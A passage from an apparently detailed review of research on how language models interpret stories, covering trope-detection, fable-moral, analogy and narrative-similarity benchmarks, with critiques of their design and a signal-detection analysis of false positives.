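The passage for Blatant Lies is less ambiguous. A woman hides from Mitch how far she went to get his attention, and tells him that she came to Bodega Bay mainly to visit a friend. The synopsis explicitly describes her as lying, but nothing suggests that Mitch could tell. Without chain of thought, this trope also had the fewest answers marked wrong, as one would expect if some of the "yes" answers on the other two were right, but the difference is too small to rule out chance.

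Even careful researchers produce faulty edits. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) used language models to write contradictions into short stories and filter out the failures. At least three people then judged each remaining edit, and they accepted only 207 of about 300. If a similar share of the trope insertions went wrong, GPT-4 would have been right to answer "yes" in several cases for each trope.

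The question was also loosely worded. A synopsis with a lie in it is "related" to Blatant Lies, so inserting the lie made "yes" a defensible answer even if the trope was absent.

The chain-of-thought prompt also favoured answering "yes". It included a worked example, and both of the examples that Su and colleagues wrote end in "yes". One of them, for a trope about a murder victim who was a bad person, cites evidence that he was bad and then that he was killed, and concludes that the trope applies. The prompt also told the model to explain why the plot depicts the trope, which makes sense only if the trope is present.

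Still, the prompt can't easily explain the whole increase. On 100 unaltered synopses and 20 tropes, chain of thought gave GPT-4 only about 9% more "yes" answers, judging by the precision and recall that Su and colleagues report. On the altered synopses, "yes" answers rose by 22%, from 65 to 79 out of 90. Most of this increase came from Blatant Lies, which rose from 19 to 29, a change that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The increase for Kick the Dog could be due to chance, and Big Bad fell by one.

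With chain of thought, GPT-4 also listed the sentences it was using as evidence. Those lists could have shown whether its "yes" answers came from the inserted passage, as Jia and Liang showed for their systems, but Su and colleagues don't report them for this experiment. They also tested only one model. With only 30 synopses, a count of 19 is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 78%. GPT-4 was probably easy to push towards "yes" with part of a trope, but the results don't show how often a passage changed its answer, or whether it responded to keywords, to the loose question, or to a trope that was really there.

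### Choosing the moral of a fable

Researchers can also leave the story unchanged and plant misleading details in multiple-choice questions, by writing wrong answers that would attract a careless reader. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) contains 709 fables and short stories, averaging 133 words, mostly from the Western tradition and many of them Aesop's. The model has to pick each one's moral from five options, and the correct one comes from the original author or a later translator.

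The other four are distractors, wrong options that each appeal to a different kind of careless reading:

- The similar-character moral belongs to another fable with the same or similar animals.
- The trait-injected moral also belongs to another fable, with words added that describe this fable's characters.
- The feature-based moral was written by GPT-4o, which saw a list of the characters' traits but not the story.
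- The partial-story moral was also written by GPT-4o, which saw only the first 10% of the sentences. The average fable has fewer than six sentences, so this usually means the opening sentence.

In *The Wolf and the Crane*, a wolf has a bone stuck in his throat and promises a reward to anyone who removes it. A crane puts her head in his mouth and pulls the bone out. When she asks for her reward, he calls her ungrateful, since she got her head back unharmed. The correct moral is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked."

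The paper doesn't say which method produced each distractor, but one can guess. "There is nothing more valuable than liberty" probably comes from another fable about a wolf. A moral about unity that calls "ungrateful dissension" both brave and slavish must be the one with added traits. "Gratitude can turn pain into promise" seems to be built from the characters' traits, and "Desperation can turn foes into allies" from the opening. This last moral fits the story quite well until the wolf refuses to pay, so a reader needs the ending to reject it.

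However, matching words could still lead to the correct answer here, because the fable mentions a reward three times and the correct moral is the only option that contains the word.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right moral for 84.8% of the fables and GPT-4o for 84.0%, compared with 20% for guessing. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.7% and Llama 3.3 73.6%. Three small open models scored between 28% and 47%. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

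The partial-story moral was the most common wrong choice for every model. GPT-4o chose it for 8.1% of the fables and the feature-based moral for 4.9%. It chose the similar-character and trait-injected morals, which come closest to testing for keyword reliance, for only 1.6% and 1.3%. These results suggest that a shared animal or a few familiar adjectives rarely misled GPT-4o, a large model from 2024.

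The kinds of distractor are hard to compare, though, because GPT-4o was given material from this fable when it wrote the two more tempting kinds, while the other two began as morals of different stories. Adding traits also left some of those morals close to nonsense, such as the one about unity. Models may have rejected them as irrelevant or badly written without understanding the plot.

Marcuzzo and colleagues conclude that a model's size matters more than its ability to reason at length, but their evidence is mixed. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored only 66.3%. But DeepSeek R1 reached 77.0%, over six points more than DeepSeek V3, which they describe as its counterpart without reasoning.

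### Adding traits and tautologies to the fables

In another version of MORABLES, the researchers also changed the fables. They replaced characters with similar ones, for example turning a mountain that gives birth to a mouse into a volcano that gives birth to a rat. They gave characters traits from another fable, and they added a tautology such as "It is what it is" at the beginning or end. For each added trait or tautology, they included a matching moral among the options, such as "Accept things as they are."

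The table shows GPT-4o's results. The last column is what remains after subtracting the right answers and the planted morals.

| Change to the fable | Right | Chose a planted moral | Chose another wrong moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | – | 16.0% |
| Characters swapped | 82.2% | – | 17.8% |
| Traits added | 81.0% | 1.8% | 17.2% |
| Tautology at the start | 79.8% | 2.8% | 17.4% |
| Tautology at the end | 80.0% | 4.9% | 15.1% |
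| Tautologies at both ends | 75.7% | 7.8% | 16.5% |
| All of these | 71.7% | 11.2% | 17.1% |

With all the changes applied at once, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 12.3 points, and it chose planted morals for 11.2% of the fables. Its other errors stayed nearly constant throughout. The changes therefore gave it new wrong answers that it sometimes chose, rather than making it worse at fables in general. This is much better evidence than the trope experiment provides, because it includes a score from before the changes and shows which wrong answers accounted for the new errors.

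This doesn't explain why GPT-4o chose the planted morals. "Accept things as they are" is reasonable advice, and GPT-4o might sometimes have chosen it even with the original fable. To find out, the researchers would have had to offer the planted morals with the original text. The larger number of options was not the main cause, since GPT-4o scored only slightly higher, 73.1%, when they cut the list back to five.

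The position of the tautologies matters too. Llama 3.3 chose the planted moral for 9.5% of the fables when the tautology came last and 2.2% when it came first. This may be because editors and translators often print a fable's moral as the last line, as Marcuzzo and colleagues mention. A reader may therefore take a general statement after the story for the author's stated moral and look for the option that matches.

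### Judging each moral alone

A model can pick the best of five morals even if it can't identify the other four as wrong. Marcuzzo and colleagues tested whether models could reject wrong morals, using two versions of the task. In the true/false version, the model judged each of the 3,545 morals separately. In the "none of the others" version, it saw five options, but "None of the other options" replaced the correct moral and became the right answer.

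| Model | Right, original version | True/false precision | True/false recall | Right, "none of the others" | Wrong choices it had earlier called false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.8% | 53.4% | 92.1% | 17.3% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 51.8% | 91.6% | 30.1% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.7% | 45.1% | 92.5% | 29.3% | 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 45.1% | 89.8% | 25.5% | 18% |
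| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.6% | 47.2% | 89.7% | 12.5% | 30% |
| o3-mini | 66.3% | 55.8% | 79.1% | 19.0% | 44% |

o3-mini had the best precision in the true/false version, at 55.8%, but more than four in ten of the morals it called true were still wrong. GPT-4o accepted about nine in ten of the correct morals but also about one in five of the distractors. For a typical fable, it accepted the correct moral and nearly one distractor. Accuracy alone obscures these errors, because GPT-4o judged 81.3% of the statements correctly, while a model that always answered "false" would get 80%.

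When the correct moral was missing, every model chose "none" less than a third of the time. The last column of the table shows how often their wrong choices contradicted their own verdicts in the true/false version. Marcuzzo and colleagues report that the best models contradict themselves in roughly 20% of cases, which is a share of the wrong choices. GPT-4o contradicted itself on about 106 of the 709 fables, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 220.

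These contradictions, in which a model rejected a moral shown alone but later chose it over "none", suggest that the models avoided the "none" option. The researchers suggest that training may have taught models to go along with what a user offers. Avoiding "none" is a habit in answering multiple-choice questions and doesn't show that a model misread the fable.

However, it explains only a minority of GPT-4o's errors. For about 55% of all the fables, GPT-4o chose a wrong moral that it had also called true. Either it misunderstood those fables or the morals partly fit them. A fable can support more than one lesson, so a reader of the wolf and the crane might accept that desperation turns foes into allies. Marcuzzo and colleagues tried to remove such options by having two people check each fable, and they replaced at least one moral or distractor in 152 fables. But the checkers were choosing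 among five morals, and a distractor that is clearly worse than the right answer can still seem true when judged alone.

The models did better when they wrote their own morals without being given options. Annotators rated how well these morals fitted the fables on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means that a moral captures part of the message and 4 means that it is a good fit. The average rating was 3.83 for GPT-4o, 3.76 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.66 for Llama 3.3, but the ratings varied widely.

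### Answers from memory

A model might also have learned a fable's moral from its training data. Aesop's fables are widely available online, often with their morals attached, and Marcuzzo and colleagues call this the main limitation of their test. Swapping the characters lowered GPT-4o's score by less than two points, but the model could still have relied on memory, just as anyone who knows the fable of the mountain that gave birth to a mouse will recognise it with a volcano and a rat.

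GPT-4o could often identify a fable's moral without reading the fable. In a preliminary test where models chose between the true moral and its opposite, it was right 97.6% of the time with the fable and 89.8% without it. It may have memorized the morals or simply picked the more sensible advice. The researchers report this check only for the two-option test, so it's unclear how well a model could do on the five-option version without the fable.

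Changing names can matter far more when a test uses famous characters. *Beyond Math* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 on six tasks about characters in television series, films and novels, such as identifying the speaker. Replacing the characters' names reduced accuracy by up to about 45%. People did about as well with the new names as with the originals, and none of them found that a replacement had changed the correct answer.

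In a separate test, the models had to identify which work a passage came from. GPT-4o was right 98% of the time with the original names and 40% with names from another culture, so a model can sometimes recognize a story even after its names are changed.

Models that rely on memory can also answer wrongly when a question describes a famous text incorrectly. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models 236 questions written by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. One question quotes Othello's declaration that he loves Desdemona and asks how it shows his jealous suspicions. He has none at that point in the play, so a good answer has to reject the premise. The models averaged 25.4% on the 20 questions in the category that includes misleading premises and altered wording. Foster and colleagues write that many wrong answers came from models giving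 a familiar interpretation without checking it against the passage.

That average includes small models and two that weren't trained as assistants, so it is a poor guide to how the strongest models perform. Claude Fable 5 scored highest on the whole benchmark, with 72.3%. But all 17 models, including Fable 5, scored zero on a question about Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot, because none adequately explained how the new style turned the speech into a parody. The researchers did not ask the same questions about unaltered texts, so these results can't show how much the alterations lowered scores.

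### Planted facts and small edits in newer tests

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the trope insertion experiment on newer models. In the closest test with models from late 2025 and 2026, the stories include a fact that a character can't know. In one story from *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus, who stops out of Mark's sight beside someone bleeding in the undergrowth. Mark calls the dog, and the question is whether he will next look for Rufus or call 911 for help. The bleeding person makes calling 911 seem the natural answer, but Mark doesn't know that the person is there.

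The test has 500 such questions, each with two options, so guessing would score 50%. Claude-4.5-Opus scored 69%, Gemini-3-Pro 67%, GPT-5.4 61% and GPT-4o 49%. Two people who answered 50 questions scored 92%. These results suggest that a prominent detail can still determine a model's answer when the relation that matters, here who knows what, supports the other option.

When Yang and colleagues told the models to pay attention to what each character knew, accuracy rose by 14.8 points on average, and the best model reached 85%. They conclude that the models don't understand how people's actions depend on their knowledge. But a one-line instruction can't teach a model to make that connection, so the models must already have had some of the ability and not used it. They may also have interpreted the question as asking how the plot would continue. A writer who mentions a bleeding stranger probably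 intends the hero to find him, so a model predicting the plot might choose the emergency call. The researchers did not test the same stories without the planted fact, which would have shown how many of the errors it caused.

Their second task mixed 500 unaltered stories with an altered copy of each. In each copy, they rewrote one event so that a character acts on something the character couldn't know, and changed as little else as possible. People checked both sets. The model had to say whether each story was consistent.

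| Reader | Flawed stories caught | Sound stories accepted | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 82% | 76% |
| Claude-4.5-Opus | 48% | 88% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 93% | 60% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 86% | 28% | 57% |

Gemini-3-Pro did better than people on the flawed stories, but it also found fault with 72% of the sound ones, so much of its apparent success came from a tendency to report errors whether or not they existed. The trope experiment has no unaltered synopses for comparison, so GPT-4's 29 "yes" answers out of 30 could reflect a similar tendency.

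Ahuja and colleagues also used unaltered stories as controls, and their test has 207 flawed stories and 207 originals. To make each flawed story, they took a fact from the first act, had a model rewrite the story as if the fact were false, and joined the original first act to the rewritten remainder. This puts the contradictory passages far apart, so a reader who checks each part of the story separately won't notice anything wrong. A harder set uses stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, and nearly all the models of early 2025 did little better than chance on it.

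## Experiments that set surface resemblance against shared structure

Inserting a detail into a story sometimes changes the right answer. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the stories unedited and asking a model which of two better matches a third. If one candidate shares the third story's structure and the other only has similar people doing similar things, the model's choice shows which kind of similarity it relied on. The hawk, eagle and computer stories that Gentner and colleagues wrote in 1993 could serve as one item in such a test.

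### Near and far analogies in ARN

Sourati and colleagues made 1,096 items of this kind for ARN (Analogical Reasoning on Narratives) from 2,500 short crowdsourced narratives, each paired with a proverb. Each item has a query story and two candidate stories. The analogy is the candidate paired with the same proverb as the query, and the distractor is paired with a different one.

To measure surface similarity, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list the characters, relationships, actions, goals and locations in each story. They compared these details using a sentence encoder, which turns each text into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that texts with similar wording or subject matter get similar numbers. A distractor counted as near if it matched the query on at least three of the five kinds of detail, and as far otherwise. Every query also got one near analogy and one far analogy, so the items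 come in four combinations of near or far analogy with near or far distractor.

One item sets a far analogy against a near distractor. The query is about Johnny, who has too many projects and too little time. He keeps working as hard as he can, his boss notices, and he gets a raise and his choice of future projects. The candidates are:

- A woman spends her days crying in bed after a relationship ends. A friend persuades her to go to a party, where she meets a man. Tomorrow is their second anniversary.
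- A man has worked hard for ten years without a pay rise. He asks his boss for one, the boss refuses, and the man decides to slack off from now on.

The second story has the job, the boss, the hard work and the question of pay. The first has none of these, but it is the right answer because it also moves from a miserable time to a happy ending.

The table shows how often each reader chose the analogy. Guessing would score 50% in every column.

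| Reader | Near analogy, far distractor | Near analogy, near distractor | Far analogy, far distractor | Far analogy, near distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6% | 97.2% | 96.8% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4 | 94.0% | 92.5% | 57.1% | 29.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.1% | 81.3% | 50.4% | 21.7% |
| UnifiedQA-11B | 60.7% | 61.2% | 54.8% | 74.6% |
| Sentence encoder | 84.3% | 71.5% | 12.6% | 1.0% |

GPT-4 was almost as accurate as people when only the right answer resembled the query on the surface. When only the wrong answer did, GPT-4 scored 29.1% and people scored 91.4%.

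### What a score below chance means

GPT-4 chose the distractor in 71% of the hardest items. A model that couldn't tell the two candidates apart would choose it about half the time, so something must have drawn GPT-4 towards the wrong story. If it never recognised a shared message, and guessed whenever surface resemblance didn't decide its answer, it would have had to follow surface resemblance in at least 42% of the items to get only 29.1% right. If it never guessed, it would have followed surface resemblance in all of the 71% it got wrong.

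Each near distractor appears in two items with the same query, once against a near analogy and once against a far one. GPT-4 rejected these distractors 92.5% of the time when the alternative was a near analogy and 29.1% of the time when it was a far one, so the distractors were not simply better answers. But part of this gap may come from how the researchers obtained the analogies. GPT-3.5 drafted the near ones from a prompt that named the proverb, and the researchers edited them by hand. The far ones came from the original collection, where some stories convey their proverb rather loosely.

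GPT-4's preference also depended somewhat on the instructions, and it could give structure a little more weight when told to. It scored 29.1% on the hardest items when the researchers asked for a match in the stories' high-level message, as they did for the figures in the table. When they asked only which story was more similar, it scored 17.7%. Similar actions misled GPT-4 more than any other kind of shared detail. This suggests it may have trouble identifying tropes, since a synopsis usually describes what a character does and leaves the reader to infer why.

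Distractors that resemble the query lowered people's scores too, from 96.8% to 91.4% when the analogy was far. Two research assistants took the test, and they judged 30 items of each kind, so the drop amounts to about three answers. The drop fits the older finding that surface resemblance affects what comes to mind, but it is too small to show much by itself.

The sentence encoder's 1% score partly follows from how the researchers chose the stories, so it is a less clear case of matching on appearances than it looks. For each query, they used this same encoder to pick the far analogy, choosing the story with the same proverb that was furthest from the query. They had also used it to find distractors that were close to the query. When the encoder was then tested on which candidate was closer, it was bound to pick the wrong one nearly every time.

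Both candidates in the third column are supposed to be far from the query, so surface similarity should favour neither. But the encoder scored 12.6% there because it placed the distractor closer to the query in 87% of the items. GPT-4's 57.1% in that column therefore comes from items where surface similarity still tended to favour the wrong answer.

Because of this selection, a reader could also do very well on the hardest items by always choosing the story that looks less like the query, as Sourati and colleagues point out. UnifiedQA-11B, an older question-answering model, did best on those items but poorly on the easy ones, which this shortcut would help explain. Its 74.6% is not good evidence that it understood the stories better than GPT-4 did.

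Solved examples helped the models, especially when they stated each story's message before giving the answer. With this kind of chain of thought, the GPT models gained up to 30 points on far analogies, though all the models did slightly worse on near ones. Chain of thought may have helped here, unlike in the trope insertion experiment, because the models had to summarise each story before they had an answer to justify.

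### Abstracting stories before comparing them

Stating the message first is a simple form of abstraction. Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, developed a more elaborate one called YARN, based on Gentner's structure-mapping theory. It has three steps:

1. A language model divides each story into short event phrases, such as "Johnny had too many projects".
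2. The model replaces each phrase with a more general description. This one becomes "workload", and the model can also label it a "struggle" and the "main event" of the story. Other labels include "effort", "gain" and "loss".
3. A program pairs up the events of the two stories, adds up the similarity scores of the pairs, and picks the candidate with the highest total.

In the third step, the program takes two events from each story at a time. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ come from the query and *b*₁ and *b*₂ from a candidate, the basic score is ½[cos(*a*₁, *b*₁) + cos(*a*₂, *b*₂)], where cos measures how similar two embeddings are. This formula compares each event with its counterpart, but it doesn't compare the connection between *a*₁ and *a*₂ with the connection between *b*₁ and *b*₂. The score can therefore reflect relational structure only if the labels from the second step already contain it.

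The researchers tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides ARN, they used 360 four-option questions from StoryAnalogy, whose stories are only a sentence or two long. The rows with abstraction use the general descriptions together with labels such as "struggle".

| Method | StoryAnalogy | ARN, near analogies | ARN, far analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 50% |
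| Qwen, direct prompt | 37% | 52% | 52% |
| Qwen, direct prompt with chain of thought | 41% | 79% | 42% |
| Qwen, mapping without abstraction | 17% | 67% | 24% |
| Qwen, mapping with abstraction | 46% | 63% | 47% |
| Llama, direct prompt | 23% | 76% | 42% |
| Llama, direct prompt with chain of thought | 28% | 75% | 41% |
| Llama, mapping without abstraction | 16% | 66% | 20% |
| Llama, mapping with abstraction | 45% | 62% | 45% |

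Abstraction clearly improved the mapping program, which had scored well below chance on far analogies when it compared the original phrases. The program's advantage over direct prompting is less certain. On StoryAnalogy, it beat direct prompting by 5 points with Qwen and 17 with Llama. On ARN's far analogies, it beat direct prompting by 3 points with Llama but did worse than direct prompting with Qwen, and it scored below chance with both models.

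The direct prompts in the table were also rather weak baselines. They gave the models lists of events and told them to match these one by one. When Khojasteh and colleagues instead supplied fuller text and asked for the shared message, Qwen reached 44% on StoryAnalogy and Llama 39%. Compared with these scores, mapping improves accuracy by at most 2 points for Qwen and 6 for Llama.

The method did best on ARN's far analogies when it reduced each story to a single phrase. With these phrases, Qwen scored above chance on all four combinations. But a single phrase has no parts to align, so the method succeeded by comparing summaries rather than by mapping one structure onto another.

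Summaries work well on ARN because its items depend on proverbs. Khojasteh and colleagues object to treating a shared proverb as a shared structure. In some ARN analogies the events correspond in order, but in others only the ending matters, or the two stories illustrate one rule by opposite means, such as faithful children in one and unfaithful children in the other. Johnny's item is open to a similar objection. Things improve in both stories, but Johnny's hard work causes his raise, while nothing the heartbroken woman does in bed leads to her new relationship. People still found the intended answers easily, so most of GPT-4's errors were probably real errors by ARN's standard, even if that standard is looser than Gentner's.

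StoryAnalogy has a different flaw. The researchers suspect that grammatical similarity reveals many of the answers. One item pairs a judge who "made a sentence for the crime" with a doctor who "made a diagnosis of the disease", two texts with nearly the same grammar. A trial program that compared graphs of the sentences scored about 60%, well above both language models.

These results are weak evidence about the strongest current models. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked ARN stories far better than small Llama models did, but the study mixed near and far analogies. No one seems to have published separate scores for such models on far analogies against near distractors. *ARCANA* (2026), which tests far analogies between real-world concepts and abstract symbols rather than between stories, still reports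 a substantial gap between people and models.

### Which of two stories is more similar

The largest recent test of story comparison is a competition in which 46 teams ran their systems on the same data. Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, gave them an anchor story and two candidates and asked which candidate was more similar as a narrative. They defined narrative similarity by three aspects:

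- the course of action, meaning the sequence of events;
- the outcomes, meaning how things stand at the end;
- the abstract theme, meaning the ideas and motifs but not the concrete setting.

Names, objects and places don't count. The organisers deliberately gave the three aspects no weights, so annotators had to decide for themselves how much each one mattered.

In the example from the guidelines, Anna loses her purse and can't find it, and Dan finds it and gives it back. In story A, Brian loses his backpack and finds it after an hour's search. In story B, Alex loses an engagement ring while swimming, and Karen finds it with a magnet and returns it. B is the right answer because someone else finds and returns the lost item, as in Anna's story, even though a purse is more like a backpack than a ring.

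The real items are harder. They use Wikipedia plot summaries of four to eight sentences, and the main test has 400 of them.

| System | Right |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Word overlap | 56.25% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a simple prompt | 67% |
| Comparing embeddings, best entry | 73.5% |
| Best system | 78% |
| Majority vote of the top 20 systems | 79.25% |

Word overlap is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. It did only slightly better than guessing, so the leading systems can't have relied on shared words alone. As with ARN's 1%, this result partly reflects how the stories were selected. The organisers chose candidates using an encoder designed for narratives, and lowered the scores of those whose wording resembled the anchor's.

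Broader surface cues may still have helped. The organisers found that teams whose embeddings grouped stories by genre better also tended to judge similarity better, with a correlation of 0.67. They take this as a sign that stories in one genre share plots. But a system could also recognise two war films by their soldiers and tanks, and the correlation is consistent with both explanations. One team reviewed its own errors and thought that misleading word overlap had caused many of them.

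The winning system, described in *COGNAC at SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Erana, Islam and colleagues, 2026), handled easy and hard items differently. It asked a language model the same question several times and accepted the majority answer if the responses mostly agreed. Otherwise, it compared the stories' themes, actions and outcomes separately. Another entry, *CascadeMind at SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), broke ties with a symbolic comparison of the stories and scored 72.75%.

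Systems that relied mainly on an explicit representation of structure did worse. One turned each story into a graph and scored 57.75%, and Erana and colleagues scored at most 63% using Propp's functions. These scores don't show that structure is unimportant, because the systems may have extracted it badly or used categories that don't suit modern films.

### Replacing names with placeholders

In *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 4*, Tran Tan and Dinh Thien (2026) tested whether systems depended on names. They replaced the names of people, places and organisations with labels such as "Character_A" and "Location_1". Each character kept the same label throughout, so a reader could still follow who did what. They then trained four sentence encoders on the original stories and on the altered ones.

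| Encoder | Original names | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 66.50% | 69.25% |
| paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet-base-v2 | 66.25% | 63.00% |
| LaBSE | 60.50% | 59.75% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 61.25% | 58.00% |

Tran Tan and Dinh Thien describe the improvements as consistent, but on the test set only one encoder improved and three got worse. The best encoder's gain amounts to 11 of the 400 items, and the average over all four fell by about one point. Three of the four improved on the development set, but the researchers had also trained the encoders on those stories.

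Names therefore seem to have neither helped nor hurt these encoders much. That isn't surprising, because summaries of different films seldom share characters. The result doesn't extend to chatbots, which may have learned about the films in training.

### How far the annotators agreed

The highest possible score on this test depends on how reliable its labels are. Agreement between annotators was 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The first two annotators gave the same answer on 831 of 1,237 triples, or 67%, compared with about half expected from random guessing. They also chose the first candidate 58% of the time, a preference unrelated to the stories.

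Hatzel and colleagues used this agreement to estimate how often a single annotator was right. If two people are each right with probability *p* and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². With *p* at 78%, they would agree 66% of the time, close to the observed rate. When two such annotators agree, their answer is right about 92% of the time. For 208 triples the first two disagreed and a third person decided, so those labels are right only 78% of the time. Averaged over all the triples, the labels are about 89% accurate, so even a perfect system would be expected to match only that share of them. The organisers call this an upper bound, because the assumptions behind it don't fully hold.

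The best system and the average annotator both score 78%, but the annotator's score is estimated against the true answers, while the system's is measured against the published labels, some of which are wrong. Under the same assumptions, an annotator who is right 78% of the time would match about 72% of the published labels, since 0.78 × 0.89 + 0.22 × 0.11 is roughly 0.72. The best system may therefore have done better than a typical annotator working alone. When Erana and colleagues had people relabel the 39 sample triples, language models matched the official answers more often than those people did.

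Some items may have no correct answer. In one, the anchor story is about a tribe that captures two tourists in the Borneo jungle. The annotators chose a story in which a strongman enters Hell to lift a witch's curse over one about ivory hunters and a herd of elephants. Only eight systems agreed with them. The others may have relied on the wilderness setting, or the label may be poor. When the organisers re-examined difficult cases like this one, they found them highly ambiguous but found no clear mistakes.

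### What the filter removed

The scores are also low because the organisers kept only the triples on which two commercial language models disagreed, a filter they applied before any person saw the items. They added this step after a pilot in which models solved the task very well without any examples and people beat them by only a small margin.

Suppose two models each get 90% of triples right and make independent mistakes. Out of 1,000 triples, both will be right on 810 and both wrong on 10. The filter discards these 820 and keeps the 180 on which only one model is right, so each model would score 50% on the filtered test. A score of 67% or 78% on that test therefore doesn't measure how often a model would judge two ordinary stories correctly.

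This weakens any argument from these scores that models can match stories only by surface resemblance. The pilot suggests that on unfiltered triples the models usually chose the same story as people, and the triples left after filtering are ones on which people often disagree. But the filter also removed some evidence for that argument, because it discarded triples on which a misleading resemblance led both models to the same wrong answer. The pilot suggests that such cases were uncommon, but the organisers give no figures from it. Unlike Sourati and colleagues, they did not design the candidates to set surface resemblance against shared structure, so a model could have done well in the pilot and still fail on a far analogy with a superficially similar distractor.

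In a later study, *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) compared 100 triples of short stories that had not been filtered in this way. Language models wrote most of the stories. GPT-5 agreed with the human annotators 81% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 86% of the time.

Many of these triples were easy because the same model wrote the reference story and just one of the candidates. People nearly always chose that candidate, perhaps with little regard to plot, and GPT-5 could have made the same choice by recognising the style. In 36 of the triples, neither candidate came from the model that wrote the reference story, so shared authorship couldn't guide the choice. GPT-5 agreed with people on these 68% of the time, and people agreed with each other 75% of the time. The gap is again small, but with so few triples the true gap could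 be several points wider or zero.

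## Overinterpretation as a pattern of errors

A model that calls the roadside accident a Heroic Sacrifice may have poor discrimination, meaning that it can't tell an accidental death from a chosen one. Or it may have a low threshold, meaning that it rates the accident as a weaker match than a real sacrifice but still answers "yes" because it requires only slight evidence. Both faults cause false positives, but a low threshold doesn't show that the model misunderstood the story, and new instructions may be enough to correct the threshold.

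### Hit rates and false-alarm rates

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate help to tell the faults apart. The hit rate, also called recall, is the share of true cases to which a reader says "yes". The false-alarm rate is the share of false cases to which the reader says "yes". The table shows three imaginary readers of 1,000 synopses, 80 of which contain a Heroic Sacrifice.

| Reader | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Right "yes" answers | Wrong "yes" answers | Precision |
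|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 16% | 40 | 147 | 21% |
| Lenient | 84% | 50% | 67 | 460 | 13% |
| Guessing | 16% | 16% | 13 | 147 | 8% |

The cautious reader and the guesser give the same number of wrong "yes" answers. But the guesser says "yes" equally often to true and false cases, so the guesser's answers give no information about the films. The lenient reader gives three times as many wrong "yes" answers as the cautious reader, but distinguishes true cases from false ones just as well and needs less evidence to say "yes".

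Signal detection theory gives "equally well" an exact meaning. It assumes that each story provides some amount of evidence for the trope, and that the reader says "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold. The evidence from true cases and from false cases forms two bell curves of the same width. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives these formulas for a hit rate *H* and a false-alarm rate *F*:

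*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(16%) is about −1, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The cautious and lenient readers both have a *d*′ of 1, and the guesser has a *d*′ of 0. The cautious reader's *c* is 0.5 and the lenient reader's is −0.5. A negative *c* means that a reader says "yes" readily.

Precision mixes the two faults. It is lower for the lenient reader than for the cautious one, even though they discriminate equally well. It can also make a model that rarely answers "true" look better than it is. In the true/false version of MORABLES, o3-mini had the best precision, but its *d*′ works out to about 1.8, lower than GPT-4o's 2.2.

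### Chain of thought on the trope test

Su and colleagues compared direct answers with chain of thought on 100 synopses and 20 tropes. They report only percentages, so the counts below assume a total of 344 true cases, which is consistent with all the reported percentages.

| Model | Chain of thought | Precision | Recall | Right "yes" answers | Wrong "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No | 22.57% | 18.90% | 65 | 223 |
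| ChatGPT | Yes | 15.09% | 72.67% | 250 | 1,407 |
| GPT-4 | No | 20.86% | 50.87% | 175 | 664 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 19.19% | 51.16% | 176 | 741 |

With chain of thought, ChatGPT found 185 more true cases and gave 1,184 more wrong "yes" answers. Its F1 still rose from 20.57% to 24.99%. GPT-4 found one more true case and gave 77 more wrong "yes" answers, and its F1 fell from 29.59% to 27.91%.

The paper doesn't state the number of false cases, which is needed to tell from these counts which fault was responsible. Pairing all 100 synopses with all 20 tropes would give 2,000 cases, but ChatGPT would then have said "yes" to a larger share of the false cases than of the true ones, which doesn't fit its results on the full test.

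The full test provides a better basis for estimating the false-alarm rate. Its base rate *b* is about 8%. For precision *P* and recall *R*, the false-alarm rate is *R* × *b* ÷ (1 − *b*) × (1 ÷ *P* − 1). The table applies this formula to the scores for one trope at a time.

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 19.9% | 8.0% | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| ChatGPT with chain of thought | 71.2% | 46.6% | 0.65 | −0.24 |
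| GPT-4 | 44.4% | 16.0% | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| LLaMa-2 | 97.7% | 92.8% | 0.54 | −1.73 |

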